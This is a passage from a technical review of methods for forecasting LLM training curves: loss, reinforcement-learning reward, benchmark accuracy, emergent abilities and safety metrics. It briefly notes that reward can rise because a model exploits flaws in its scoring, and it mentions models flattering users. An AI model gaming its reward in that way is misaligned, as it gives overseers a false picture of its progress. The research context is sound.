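| Fine-tuning | 150 | 0.65 (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 133 | 0.43 (Claude Opus 5) | 0.13 |
| Community runs | 211 | 0.31 (Claude Opus 5) | 0.07 |

The community runs come from individual users and institutions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and their logs are often sparse. The other three groups come mainly from well-documented research projects.

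On the pretraining runs that both forecast, Claude Opus 5 and LC-PFN differed by 0.03 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.11), which could be chance. Picking the best of 11 language models after seeing the scores also slightly favours the language models. A forecaster with a smooth loss curve can therefore use LC-PFN, which runs on an ordinary processor, and lose little or nothing.

A plain power law does clearly worse than LC-PFN, with a skill of 0.44 against 0.62 across pretraining and fine-tuning together, even though both methods use the same ten points. Averaging a power law, an exponential and a logarithmic curve doesn't help (0.40). Evidently, ten points from the start of a run are too few to determine the curve, and LC-PFN's prior is a better way to choose among the possible curves than least squares.

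General forecasting networks for time series did even worse. Chronos-2 scored 0.17, and TimesFM-2.5 scored −0.46, much worse than repeating the last value. The short input may be part of the reason, since TimesFM-2.5 reads data in blocks and all ten points fit in one block.

The language models also saw settings and descriptions, so their scores don't reflect the run's own history alone. On loss curves, the extra information made surprisingly little difference. Claude Opus 5's skill across pretraining and fine-tuning fell from 0.71 with only the ten numbers to 0.65 with the full information, mostly because it did worse on fine-tuning. GPT-5.6 Sol's skill rose from 0.61 to 0.66. The extra information helped Claude Opus 5 most on the pretraining runs dominated by warm-up, where it cut the error by about a third.

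Some of these public logs might also have been in the language models' own training data. To partly address this, Zhao and colleagues collected 129 runs that new owners created after the main experiments' training data was fixed. On these, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 0.74 and LC-PFN scored 0.64, so there is no sign that the earlier results depended on memorization. The best smooth curve fitted with hindsight scored 0.90, and the remaining tenth of the error is mostly fluctuation that no smooth forecast could match.

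It is less clear whether to combine the methods, using each where it is strong. On the quarter of runs where LC-PFN did best, the two strongest language models had 1.35 and 1.71 times its error, while on the rest their error was 24 to 47% lower than LC-PFN's. Some of this pattern would appear even if neither method had special strengths, because sorting runs by LC-PFN's error puts its lucky forecasts in the first group and its unlucky ones in the last. A forecaster also can't know LC-PFN's error in advance, so can't use it to choose between the methods.

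### How much of the run to observe

Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on 100 pretraining and fine-tuning runs, varying the share of the run they observed before forecasting. They divided every error by the error of the same baseline, a forecast that the value at 20% of the run would stay constant.

| Share observed | Last value | LC-PFN | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.80 | 2.13 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
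| 10% | 1.77 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Subtracting these numbers from 1 gives the skill relative to the fixed yardstick. For Claude Opus 5, this skill rises from 0.33 at 5% of the run to 0.51 at 10%, 0.62 at 20% and 0.85 at 50%. LC-PFN starts at −1.13 and catches up by the 50% mark. Some of the late improvement comes from the shorter horizon, because a forecaster who has seen half the run has only half left to predict.

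The fixed yardstick is useful for deciding how long to wait, but it understates the skill of early forecasts because the value at 20% of a run isn't yet known at 5%. Measured against the last value available at 5%, LC-PFN's skill is about 1 − 2.13/2.80 = 0.24. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 5 has a skill of about 0.76 at 5% and 0.59 at 50%. Its forecasts become more accurate as the run goes on, but the error from using the last value shrinks by a larger proportion. A developer who needs a rough answer early therefore has more to gain from a forecast than one who can wait until halfway through the run.

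Tea Leaves does not settle how much a late cooldown affects forecasts of loss, because none of its pretraining or fine-tuning runs reports the shape of its learning-rate schedule. Zhao and colleagues tested this only on a small scale, with 72 runs of their own using a 124-million-parameter model. Some of these runs differed only in the length of a cooldown that began after the observed 20%, so their early curves could not show the difference. Given a description of each run, Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which of two would end with the lower loss in 73% of 33 pairs. Choosing the run that was ahead at the time was right in 45%. This suggests that a forecaster should use the planned schedule whenever it is available, either in a formula such as Tissue and colleagues' or in a prompt.

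### Fitting reward curves

Reward in reinforcement learning often rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe this shape with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0) \cdot \frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$C$ is now the compute spent on reinforcement learning, in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). $R_0$ is the starting reward and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the reward rises.

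Their largest test used a model with 8 billion parameters that learned to solve mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, the model answered each of 1,000 held-out problems 16 times, and the share of correct answers was the reward to forecast. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. They also tested Llama-4 Scout, a larger model, fitting the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extending it to 45,000.

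In both cases the later measurements lie close to the extended curve. Khatri and colleagues show this in a plot but don't give a number for the error at the end of the run. The closest figures they give are for the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling, which they estimate as 0.645 from the first half of the run and 0.655 from the whole run. Based on three repetitions of a smaller experiment, they allow an error of 0.02 in any estimated ceiling.

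The test is less demanding than the doubling of compute suggests. The fitted constants for this run are $A = 0.645$, $B = 1.70$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 10{,}909$. By the formula, the model had made 93% of its total gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% at 100,000. Since the starting reward can't be below zero, the rise over the second half is at most 0.03. A forecast that just repeated the reward at the halfway point would have been nearly right, apart from measurement noise. The sigmoid may well have done better, but the published numbers don't show by how much.

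The comparison with a power law is more informative. Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the same run, between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, and it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean solving every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours gave 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times. The two formulas differ mainly in the early part of the curve. When $C$ is much larger than $C_{\text{mid}}$, the sigmoid becomes

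$$R_C \approx A - \frac{(A - R_0)\, C_{\text{mid}}^B}{C^B},$$

which is itself a power law. But at $C_{\text{mid}}$, where the model has made half its gain, this approximation puts the gain at zero. A forecaster who fits a power law to the whole curve forces it through points that it can't match, and the estimated ceiling moves to compensate. In this run, the power law found the right ceiling only when the fit began at around 30,000 GPU-hours.

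The sigmoid has its own difficulty with early data. When $C$ is much smaller than $C_{\text{mid}}$, it is approximately

$$R_C \approx R_0 + (A - R_0)\left(\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}}\right)^B.$$

A curve with twice the total gain and a later midpoint can have the same early part, so early data can't show whether a curve will level off soon or continue to a higher ceiling. The ceiling becomes clear only once the curve has started to flatten.

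Early rewards can mislead a developer who is comparing two recipes. Khatri and colleagues found that letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the estimated reward ceiling from 0.61 to 0.645. According to the fitted constants, at 4,000 GPU-hours the run with short answers had made 70% of its total gain and the run with long answers only 12%. A developer who compared rewards at that point would probably have chosen the recipe with the lower ceiling. Fitting a sigmoid then would have helped little, because the reward in the long-answer run had barely begun to rise. Khatri and colleagues generally waited until a run had used half of its target compute before making a forecast.

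They also left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours of most runs, roughly one pass through the training problems. In this phase the reward rises almost in a straight line, and less stable recipes can stall or behave erratically. For the 8-billion-parameter run, though, fitting from the very beginning gave the same ceiling.

All of these forecasts assume that training remains stable. The recipe that Khatri and colleagues started from broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and one modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000. In both cases, the length limit cut off a growing share of answers. The sigmoid can only rise towards its ceiling, so it cannot predict such a collapse, and Zhao and colleagues found no reliable early warning of failing runs. Khatri and colleagues built their final recipe from components that had proved stable in shorter experiments, so its predictability is partly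 a result of selection, and an untested recipe may not be as predictable.

A forecast of reward doesn't reliably predict general ability. In Khatri and colleagues' small-batch runs, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while reward on held-out problems kept rising. Reward can also rise because a model has learned to exploit flaws in the scoring.

### Why public reward logs are harder to forecast

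In Tea Leaves, most methods barely improve on repeating the last observed value for reinforcement-learning runs. LC-PFN's skill of 0.13 is close to that of a simple exponential curve (0.14). Claude Opus 5 reaches 0.33 with the reward curve alone and 0.43 with the full information, so knowing the algorithm, the task and the training budget helps here. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two best models on fine-tuning, scores −0.15. It tends to predict that the reward will keep rising, and its errors grow towards the end of the run. Its 80% ranges are also too narrow, covering only 69% of outcomes.

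Noise accounts for much of the difference from Khatri and colleagues' results. They measured reward with 16,000 answers to the same 1,000 problems each time. At a success rate of 60%, the standard error from sampling the answers is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{16{,}000}} \approx 0.004,$$

or 0.4 percentage points. Public logs typically contain the reward on whatever problems the model was training on at that step. With 48 new problems and 16 answers to each, the batch size in most of Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the standard error would be 1.8 points if all 768 answers were independent. It would be 7 points if the model always got all 16 answers to a problem right or all 16 wrong. The true value lies somewhere in between. Zhao and colleagues describe a typical reward curve whose noise over the first 20% of the run is as large as its trend.

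Forecast accuracy also depends on how much of the run is observed. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to half of their longest run, while Tea Leaves shows only the first fifth, when many reward curves may not have started to bend. When Zhao and colleagues extended the observed part to half of the run on a subset of reinforcement-learning questions, LC-PFN's error relative to the last value fell from 0.83 to 0.59. Dropping the earliest part of the curve, as Khatri and colleagues recommend, reduced the relative error of the average of simple formulas from 1.37 to 0.80. Neither change improved GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts.

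Sparse logging makes forecasting harder for every kind of run. A window covering 2% of training contains a median of 7 logged points in the community runs and 59 in the curated ones. To measure this effect, Zhao and colleagues removed points from the curated curves and added noise until the curves resembled the community logs. The error of the best possible smooth curve, fitted with hindsight, rose by almost exactly enough to explain the difference between the two groups. Better descriptions of the community runs hardly changed the language models' errors.

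Within the community group, forecasts are worst on reinforcement-learning runs. For the three language models that Zhao and colleagues report separately by stage, the error on these runs was 0.96 to 1.04 times that of the last-value forecast, which is almost no improvement. The error was 0.55 to 0.64 times that of the last-value forecast on the community's fine-tuning and preference-tuning runs. A developer can avoid part of this problem by testing checkpoints at regular intervals on a fixed set of held-out problems, with several answers to each, and forecasting that score instead of the reward in the training log.

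## Predicting benchmark scores and abilities that have not yet appeared

A developer who wants to know how many exam questions or programming problems a later checkpoint will solve needs more than a loss forecast. There are four main ways to predict a later benchmark score from early checkpoints: predict the loss and convert it into accuracy, fit accuracy directly against compute, extrapolate a smoother measure of the same ability, or use a neural network trained on the histories of many other runs. These methods work best once the score has begun to rise. While the score is still no better than guessing, the forecaster needs other evidence, such as how the checkpoint responds to fine-tuning or what structures have formed inside it.

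### From loss to accuracy

The usual method has two stages. The forecaster extends the loss curve, for example with a power law, and then converts the forecast loss $L$ into accuracy with a logistic curve:

$$\text{accuracy} = b + \frac{a - b}{1 + e^{k(L - L_m)}}.$$

Here $b$ is the accuracy from guessing, $a$ is the ceiling, $L_m$ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between the two, and $k$ sets how steep the curve is. For a four-option test with $b$ = 25%, $a$ = 90%, $k$ = 8 and $L_m$ = 2.5, a forecast loss of 2.50 gives an accuracy of 25 + 65/2 = 57.5%. If the true loss is 2.45, the accuracy is 63.9%, so an error of 0.05 in the loss becomes an error of 6.4 points in accuracy.

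| Forecast loss | Accuracy | Accuracy if the loss is 0.05 lower | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.90 | 27.5% | 28.7% | 1.2 |
| 2.70 | 35.9% | 40.0% | 4.1 |
| 2.50 | 57.5% | 63.9% | 6.4 |
| 2.30 | 79.1% | 82.3% | 3.2 |

On the steep part of the curve, a loss forecast is useful only if its error is very small. In the earlier example, the power law that ignored the cooldown missed the final loss by 0.068, which could mean an error of nearly 9 points of accuracy here.

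The forecaster also has to estimate the curve's constants. Suppose the run's loss has fallen from 3.10 to 2.90, which on this curve means accuracy has risen from 25.5% to 27.5%. A test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the rise is hard to distinguish from noise, and the scores contain almost no information about the curve's midpoint or ceiling. At this stage the forecaster has to use a curve fitted to other models.

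Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, used an exponential curve instead of a logistic one to relate loss to the average error rate over many benchmarks. Using models trained with 20 times less compute, they predicted this average with a relative error of 3.6% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and 0.05% for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The second error is so small that luck probably played a part. They found that individual benchmarks were much noisier than the average, and that fitting a good law took more compute for benchmark error than for loss.

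### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

A model can get better at predicting the right answer and still start to choose a wrong one. Suppose an early checkpoint gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the best wrong answer 1%, with the rest spread over other text. A later checkpoint gives them 4% and 5%, perhaps because it has learned what kind of answer the question calls for. The probability of the right answer has doubled, so the loss on it has fallen by 0.69 nats, but the model now gets the question wrong because it gives the wrong answer a higher probability.

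In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between a model's training compute and its score at each stage of computing accuracy. On ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. When they divided the probability of the right answer by the total for all the listed answers, only about 40% of questions remained above that threshold. Converting the resulting probabilities into right or wrong reduced the correlations again.

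Some of that last drop is unavoidable, because a score that can only be 0 or 1 can't follow compute closely on a single question. Averaging over hundreds of questions restores part of the trend. The earlier drop is a bigger problem for forecasters because it comes from changes in the probabilities of wrong answers, which a loss forecast doesn't cover. The Brier score, which changes smoothly and uses the probabilities of all the listed answers, was hardly more predictable than the share of probability given to the right answer.

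Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed 46 tasks from Gadre and colleagues' study and found that scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other tasks, scores fell, changed direction, showed no trend, were very noisy or jumped suddenly.

The trend can also depend on which text the researcher uses to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web-based datasets, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of questions about a passage. The RedPajama models reached good scores sooner when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the C4 models did when they measured it on computer code. A forecaster who follows one run on unchanged data does not need to compare datasets, but may face the same problem if the developer changes the data mixture during training.

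The 39% figure comes from one set of models, so it is not a general success rate for forecasts. It also measures how well a simple curve fits, which means a task with a sudden but regular S-shaped rise counts as a failure. Whether a trend appears also depends on the range of the models' losses. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, DataDecide's models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, but Gadre and colleagues' models covered a wider range and did show one.

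### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, dispute the claim that benchmark scores are unreliable to forecast. Their law leaves out the loss altogether:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}.$$

$C$ is the training compute, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants for each benchmark. $Q$ is the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. The formula produces an S-shaped curve with only two constants to estimate.

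Suppose a model scores 40% on a four-option test after 10²⁰ FLOPs and another scores 50% after 10²¹. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing and dividing by the remaining 75% gives $Q$ = 0.20 and 0.33, so $-\ln Q$ is 1.61 and 1.10. Ten times the compute multiplied $-\ln Q$ by 0.68. Another factor of ten should bring it to 0.75, which corresponds to $Q$ = 0.47 and an accuracy of about 60%. If the second score had been 51%, the forecast would have been about 62%. An error of one point in the latest score therefore changes the forecast by about two points.

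To test the law, Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on a fixed mixture of web text, code and mathematics, with 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted its constants to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The mean error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points. It was 0.5 points on SciQ (science questions) and 5.6 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). A more flexible formula, which allows the trend to change once, had a larger mean error, 2.5 points, but did better on half of the benchmarks.

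Krajewski and colleagues also compared the direct law with the two-stage method. The direct law had a mean error of 1.5 points, against 4.7 for the two-stage method with a logistic curve and 4.4 with a straight line. They attribute the difference to the second stage amplifying errors from the first. This is plausible, but the two-stage formulas also fitted the smaller models less closely on average, so some of the difference may come from the choice of curves.

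Krajewski and colleagues respond to Lourie and colleagues that scores become predictable if the data mixture stays fixed and the models have enough compute to pass an initial threshold, which differs between benchmarks. They excluded models that scored less than 5 points above chance from the fit. When they trained a second series of models on C4 alone, the law fitted eight benchmarks well, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. They also accept that some composite tests may improve in jumps or even get worse for a while. Their results are therefore largely compatible with those of Lourie and colleagues, who show that a forecaster can't assume a smooth trend on an arbitrary benchmark. Krajewski and colleagues show such a trend on many popular benchmarks, once scores are clearly above chance.

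The direct law needs an adjustment before a forecaster can use it within one run. Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to the final checkpoints of separate runs, each with the same number of tokens per parameter, whereas in a single run this number grows with every step. Their extended law has separate terms for the number of parameters $N$ and tokens $D$:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

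Within a run, $N$ is constant, so the first term is a fixed floor and the formula has the same shape as the power law for loss. The extended law had a mean error of 1.8 points on held-out models, but these were also finished models. Intermediate checkpoints that have not had a cooldown may score below the curve.

### Smoother proxy metrics

A forecaster can also replace accuracy with a related measurement that changes more steadily, commonly bits per byte. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), a study of training on limited data, compared models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters and again found smoother trends in bits per byte than in accuracy. Accuracy varied considerably between checkpoints, especially for small models.

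Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, use more of the model's output. They take a solution written by an expert, which can be a person or a stronger model, and run the checkpoint over it without generating any text. At each token, they record statistics such as how uncertain the checkpoint was and whether the expert's next token was among its five most probable. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still get better at predicting the tokens of the solution. They average each of the ten statistics in eight ways, for example by giving more weight to rare tokens, which gives 80 possible proxies.

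To choose a proxy for a benchmark, Patel and colleagues fit a power law to each candidate over the first half of the available checkpoints and keep the one whose curve best predicts the second half. They tested the method on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. For ten multiple-choice benchmarks, they used checkpoints up to step 80,000 to predict accuracy at step 1.4 million, after about 18 times as much training. The mean error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute.

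The proxy beat each rival on seven of the ten benchmarks. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing a sensible ending to a passage, its error was 0.3 points, compared with 9.4 for the loss-based curve. But the proxy missed by 6.9 points on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, where the compute-based curve was almost exactly right. All ten errors come from one target checkpoint in one run, so they don't show how accurate the method would be on another model.

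A forecast also requires the future value of the proxy. Patel and colleagues describe the accuracy test as fitting a curve from each predictor to accuracy, which suggests that they measured the loss and the proxy at the final checkpoint instead of forecasting them. If so, the 2.4 points don't include the error from forecasting those values. They tested forecasts of the proxy separately, on six harder reasoning benchmarks. Using checkpoints up to step 350,000, they extended the proxy over about four times as much training, with a mean error of 3% of the proxy's range. They didn't test forecasts of accuracy on these benchmarks.

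Other evidence suggests that proxies contain information about ability very early. On DataDecide, the best of the 80 proxies correctly ranked more than 85% of pairs of training datasets using about a hundred-thousandth of the larger models' compute. That figure overstates the accuracy a developer could expect, because choosing the best proxy requires knowing the results. No single proxy was best in all of Patel and colleagues' experiments.

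Faster tests can also help by giving the forecaster more data points to fit. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained a small network to estimate the probability that a checkpoint will answer a question correctly, based on the checkpoint's internal activity as it processes the question. This cut evaluation time from about an hour to three minutes. On six benchmarks, the network was right about 79% of the time in giving a higher probability to a question the model answered correctly than to one it got wrong, compared with 58% for a method based on loss. A network trained on an early checkpoint can be reused on later ones, but only once they exist, so the method speeds up measurement and doesn't replace a forecast.

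### Forecasters trained on other runs

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) forecast benchmark accuracy with a small neural network instead of choosing a formula. The network, NeuNeu, has 19.5 million parameters. It takes as input the run's past accuracies on a benchmark, the amount of compute between them, the probabilities that the latest checkpoint gives to 256,000 tokens of text, and the forecast horizon, measured in further compute. It outputs five percentiles for the future accuracy.

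Hu and colleagues trained NeuNeu on 9,504 accuracy curves from 144 DataDecide runs, each tested on 66 tasks. They randomly removed 40% of the checkpoints so that the network would learn to handle gaps. In the test, it predicted the rest of each new run from the first 20%. The test models included ones with a different random seed, ones trained on a dataset that wasn't used to train NeuNeu, five sizes of Pythia and a 7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture.

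NeuNeu's mean error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. The logistic curves were given the true future loss, so all of their error came from converting loss to accuracy. The logistic curves' error was about four times as large on Pythia and the model with the different architecture as on runs that differed only in the random seed. NeuNeu's 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the outcomes. In 76.6% of pairs of runs, NeuNeu correctly predicted which would finish with the higher score, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves.

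Hu and colleagues attribute roughly 90% of the improvement to the flexible network and the run's own accuracy history, and the other 10% to the token probabilities. Replacing the token probabilities with average loss gave no benefit. The logistic method used one curve per task for all runs and didn't adjust it to the early scores of the run being forecast. Shifting the curve to pass through those scores might narrow the gap.

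It is harder to say how much NeuNeu improves on assuming that accuracy will stay at its last measured value, because the main comparison doesn't include that baseline. An error of 2 points is impressive if accuracy rises by 20 points over the rest of the run, but not if it rises by 2. The error also varied between tasks, with 0.5 points on HellaSwag and 5.3 on BoolQ. All 66 tasks are multiple choice, so the result may not extend to writing code or using tools.

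Li and Liu report a similar experiment on DataDecide, using TabPFN, a pretrained network for tables of data. Its error in predicting the average score on ten benchmarks was 0.64 points for model sizes it had examples of and 1.62 for two larger sizes. The error of a method based on decision trees rose from 0.70 to 3.40. Such methods can't easily predict values outside the range of their training data, and 84% of the 1-billion-parameter models finished with higher accuracy than any model in the training data.

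### Choosing a method

| Method | Data for the fit | Longest horizon in the test | Mean error in points | Error of alternatives on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic link, tested by Hu and colleagues | 144 other runs, plus the true future loss | 5 times the training observed | 3.56 | 1.99 (NeuNeu) |
| Direct law, tested by Krajewski and colleagues | smaller finished models | 6.7 times the compute | 1.5 | 4.4 and 4.7 (loss first) |
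| Proxy, tested by Patel and colleagues | early checkpoints of the same run | 18 times the training observed | 2.4 | 5.9 (loss), 5.5 (compute) |
| NeuNeu, tested by Hu and colleagues | 144 other runs and the first 20% of this one | 5 times the training observed | 1.99 | 3.56 (logistic link) |

The mean errors come from different models and benchmarks, so a lower error doesn't show that a method is better. The choice of method depends mostly on the available data. A developer who has a series of smaller finished models can fit the direct law. There is less evidence that this law works within a single run, where Patel and colleagues found that a curve based on compute was about as inaccurate as one based on loss. A developer with only one run can try a proxy if good written solutions exist. NeuNeu suits multiple-choice tests on models that resemble the public ones it learned from.

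Forecasters should keep the test format fixed, whatever method they use. *No Second Run* (2026) reports that a checkpoint's score can differ greatly depending on whether the evaluator compares the probabilities of given answers, asks the question directly or first shows worked examples. The format that gives the highest score can change during training, so the study tests each checkpoint in every available format and keeps the highest score. This reduces the risk of missing an ability but favours lucky results, so a forecaster who does the same should use the same number of formats for every checkpoint.

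### Whether sudden abilities are an artefact of the metric

On some benchmarks, models score at chance over a wide range of sizes and then improve quickly. Researchers have called this emergence since a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues. It is the hardest case to forecast, because a forecaster can't tell from flat scores whether an ability is about to appear or never will.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that abilities often appear to emerge suddenly because of the metric used. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and then 0.9, the score goes from 0.1% to 2.8% and then 35%, or about 0, 6 and 70 correct answers on a test of 200 questions. The scoring rule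 turns a steady improvement in per-token accuracy into a jump in the score. On this view, a forecaster should track $p$, or use enough questions and attempts to measure very low success rates.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, reply that people often care about the abrupt metric itself, since a program with one wrong line may be useless however probable the other lines were. They add that smooth metrics don't always remove the jump. On MMLU (a broad exam) and CommonsenseQA, they still saw emergence when they measured the probability of the right answer.

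The second reply weakens the claim that emergence is only an artefact, but it doesn't rule out a smoother metric that nobody has tried. The choice of metric matters a lot. In later work, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the log-probability of the right answer followed compute far better than its share of the probability given to the listed answers. Even a smooth metric may be of limited use for predicting when an ability will appear, because it can show that a model is improving without showing when the right answer will become more likely than the wrong ones.

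### Fine-tuning early checkpoints

Snell and colleagues' own method detects abilities that are close to appearing. They found that fine-tuning checkpoints on a task made the ability emerge in weaker models than prompting alone did, and that with more fine-tuning data it emerged in even weaker ones. A forecaster can measure this shift and use it to predict where the ability would emerge with almost no fine-tuning.

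They describe each curve as flat up to a certain loss and rising in a straight line after it:

$$\text{score} = A \cdot \max(E - L,\, 0) + B,$$

where $L$ is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, $B$ is the score before emergence, $A$ is the slope and $E$ is the loss at which the score starts to rise. The second formula describes how $E$ depends on the number of fine-tuning examples $D$:

$$E(D) = k \,(\ln D)^{\alpha} + C.$$

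The forecaster fits the constants $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ to all the fine-tuned checkpoints together. To predict emergence under ordinary prompting, they set $D$ to the number of examples in the prompt.

Suppose, for simplicity, that $\alpha$ is 1. A task emerges at a loss of 2.16 after fine-tuning on 6,400 examples and at 2.05 after fine-tuning on 400, so the loss at emergence falls by 0.11 as $\ln D$ falls by 2.8. For a prompt with five examples, $\ln D is another 4.4 lower, and the forecast loss at emergence is about 1.88. The extrapolation spans a wider range of $\ln D$ than the data, so small measurement errors grow. If the second measurement had been 2.04 instead of 2.05, the forecast would have been about 1.85.

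Snell and colleagues tested the method with intermediate checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a public model family, on four benchmarks where larger models were already known to improve suddenly. They predicted the point of emergence to within 0.1 nats on all four, and often more closely. In the best cases, the checkpoints they used had been trained with a quarter of the compute needed for emergence. The checkpoints can come from a single run, because models of different sizes with the same loss scored similarly, even after fine-tuning.

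An error of 0.1 nats can still mean a long delay. In the loss curve fitted by hand in the previous section, going from 2.51 to 2.41 takes nearly four times as many tokens. The forecaster also has to predict when the run will reach the critical loss, which adds uncertainty.

The method also needs training examples for the task, and developers may have few for a dangerous ability. It predicts when a score will start to rise, but not how high it will go. The four benchmarks were chosen because emergence had already happened on them, so the test doesn't show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears.

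*No Second Run* briefly fine-tuned 23 checkpoints on the same small dataset, giving the earliest ones more passes because they followed instructions less well. The untuned checkpoints' scores didn't fully predict how well they would do after further training, which supports the general idea that fine-tuning reveals differences hidden in ordinary scores.

### Forecasting from an internal precursor

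Some abilities depend on a mechanism that forms earlier and can be measured inside the model. Howe's early-warning rule for copying uses such a mechanism, and it gave a median warning of 975 steps in 30 transformers. The work is a single-author preprint from July 2026, and the models had only two layers and learned artificial languages, so it shows that the approach can work in a simple setting.

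If a sequence contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, a model that can copy predicts B. This requires two attention heads, which are components that let a model draw on earlier tokens. One looks at the token just before each position, so the model records at B's position that A came before it. The other, called an induction head, uses these records to find a position preceded by the current token and copies the token there. In Howe's runs, the first head formed before the induction head. Howe set an alarm to trigger when a measure of this previous-token attention crossed a fixed threshold.

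A forecast of this kind also shouldn't predict an ability that won't appear. Howe trained ten models on the same language without any repeated sequences, so they had nothing to learn copying from. The first head never formed, and the rule gave no false alarms. With only ten runs, though, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 26%.

Howe then designed a language to make the rule fail. Each token depended partly on the previous one, so the first head was useful even without copying. The rule gave false alarms on all 10 runs in which the model couldn't learn to copy. A precursor is evidence of the later ability only if it has no other use, which is hard to establish for a model trained on ordinary text.

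Howe remedied this by also requiring a second sign, a slight improvement in copying at the same checkpoint. The combined rule, which Howe had again fixed in advance, gave no false alarms on the ten blocked runs. In ten runs where the model learned to copy, its median warning came 1,900 steps ahead. The second sign is specific to copying, so another ability would need its own.

The warning time also depends on the training settings: halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the precursor and the ability. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84% of the time until the ability appeared, so a better forecast multiplies the alarm time by about 1.19. An alarm at step 5,000 puts the ability at about step 5,950, with a range from 5,550 to 6,800. Howe fixed that range before testing it on five new runs with another learning rate, and all five outcomes fell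 inside it. Ranges that contain the outcome only 60% of the time would also pass this test about 8% of the time.

In public checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo and OLMo 2, the precursor also came before the ability. After 1 billion tokens, OLMo 2 had the precursor but couldn't yet copy. At the next observation in Howe's data, at 21 billion tokens, it had both. Checkpoints this far apart confirm the order but give little information about how far in advance the precursor appears. For most abilities that developers worry about, researchers don't yet know of any precursor to measure.

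## Forecasting safety metrics

Training is designed to lower the loss, and most benchmark scores tend to rise as a result. But no known law links the loss to how often a model flatters its users or recites private text, so a safety score can rise for a while and then fall. It can also change abruptly when a new training stage begins, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning reward different behaviour from pretraining.

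The rate of harmful answers shows how a reversal can happen. A model gives a harmful answer only if it doesn't refuse and is able to produce one:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{no refusal}) \times P(\text{able} \mid \text{no refusal}).$$

Suppose an early checkpoint attempts 90% of harmful requests and succeeds in 20% of those attempts, so it fulfills 18% of the requests. Later in pretraining, it still attempts 90% but succeeds in 60% of those attempts, so the share it fulfills rises to 54%. Fine-tuning then teaches it to refuse all but 10% of the requests, and the share falls to 6%. A curve fitted to the first two scores would have predicted a further rise. It is better to forecast the attempt rate and the success rate separately, because the success rate behaves much like a benchmark score, while the attempt rate depends mostly on training that the model hasn't had yet.

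### Safety scores that follow capability

Some safety benchmarks mostly measure ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) condensed each model's results on ordinary capability tests into a single score and correlated these scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Many of the correlations were strong. More capable models did better on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. They looked less safe on tests of hazardous knowledge because they knew more. Ren and colleagues worried that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

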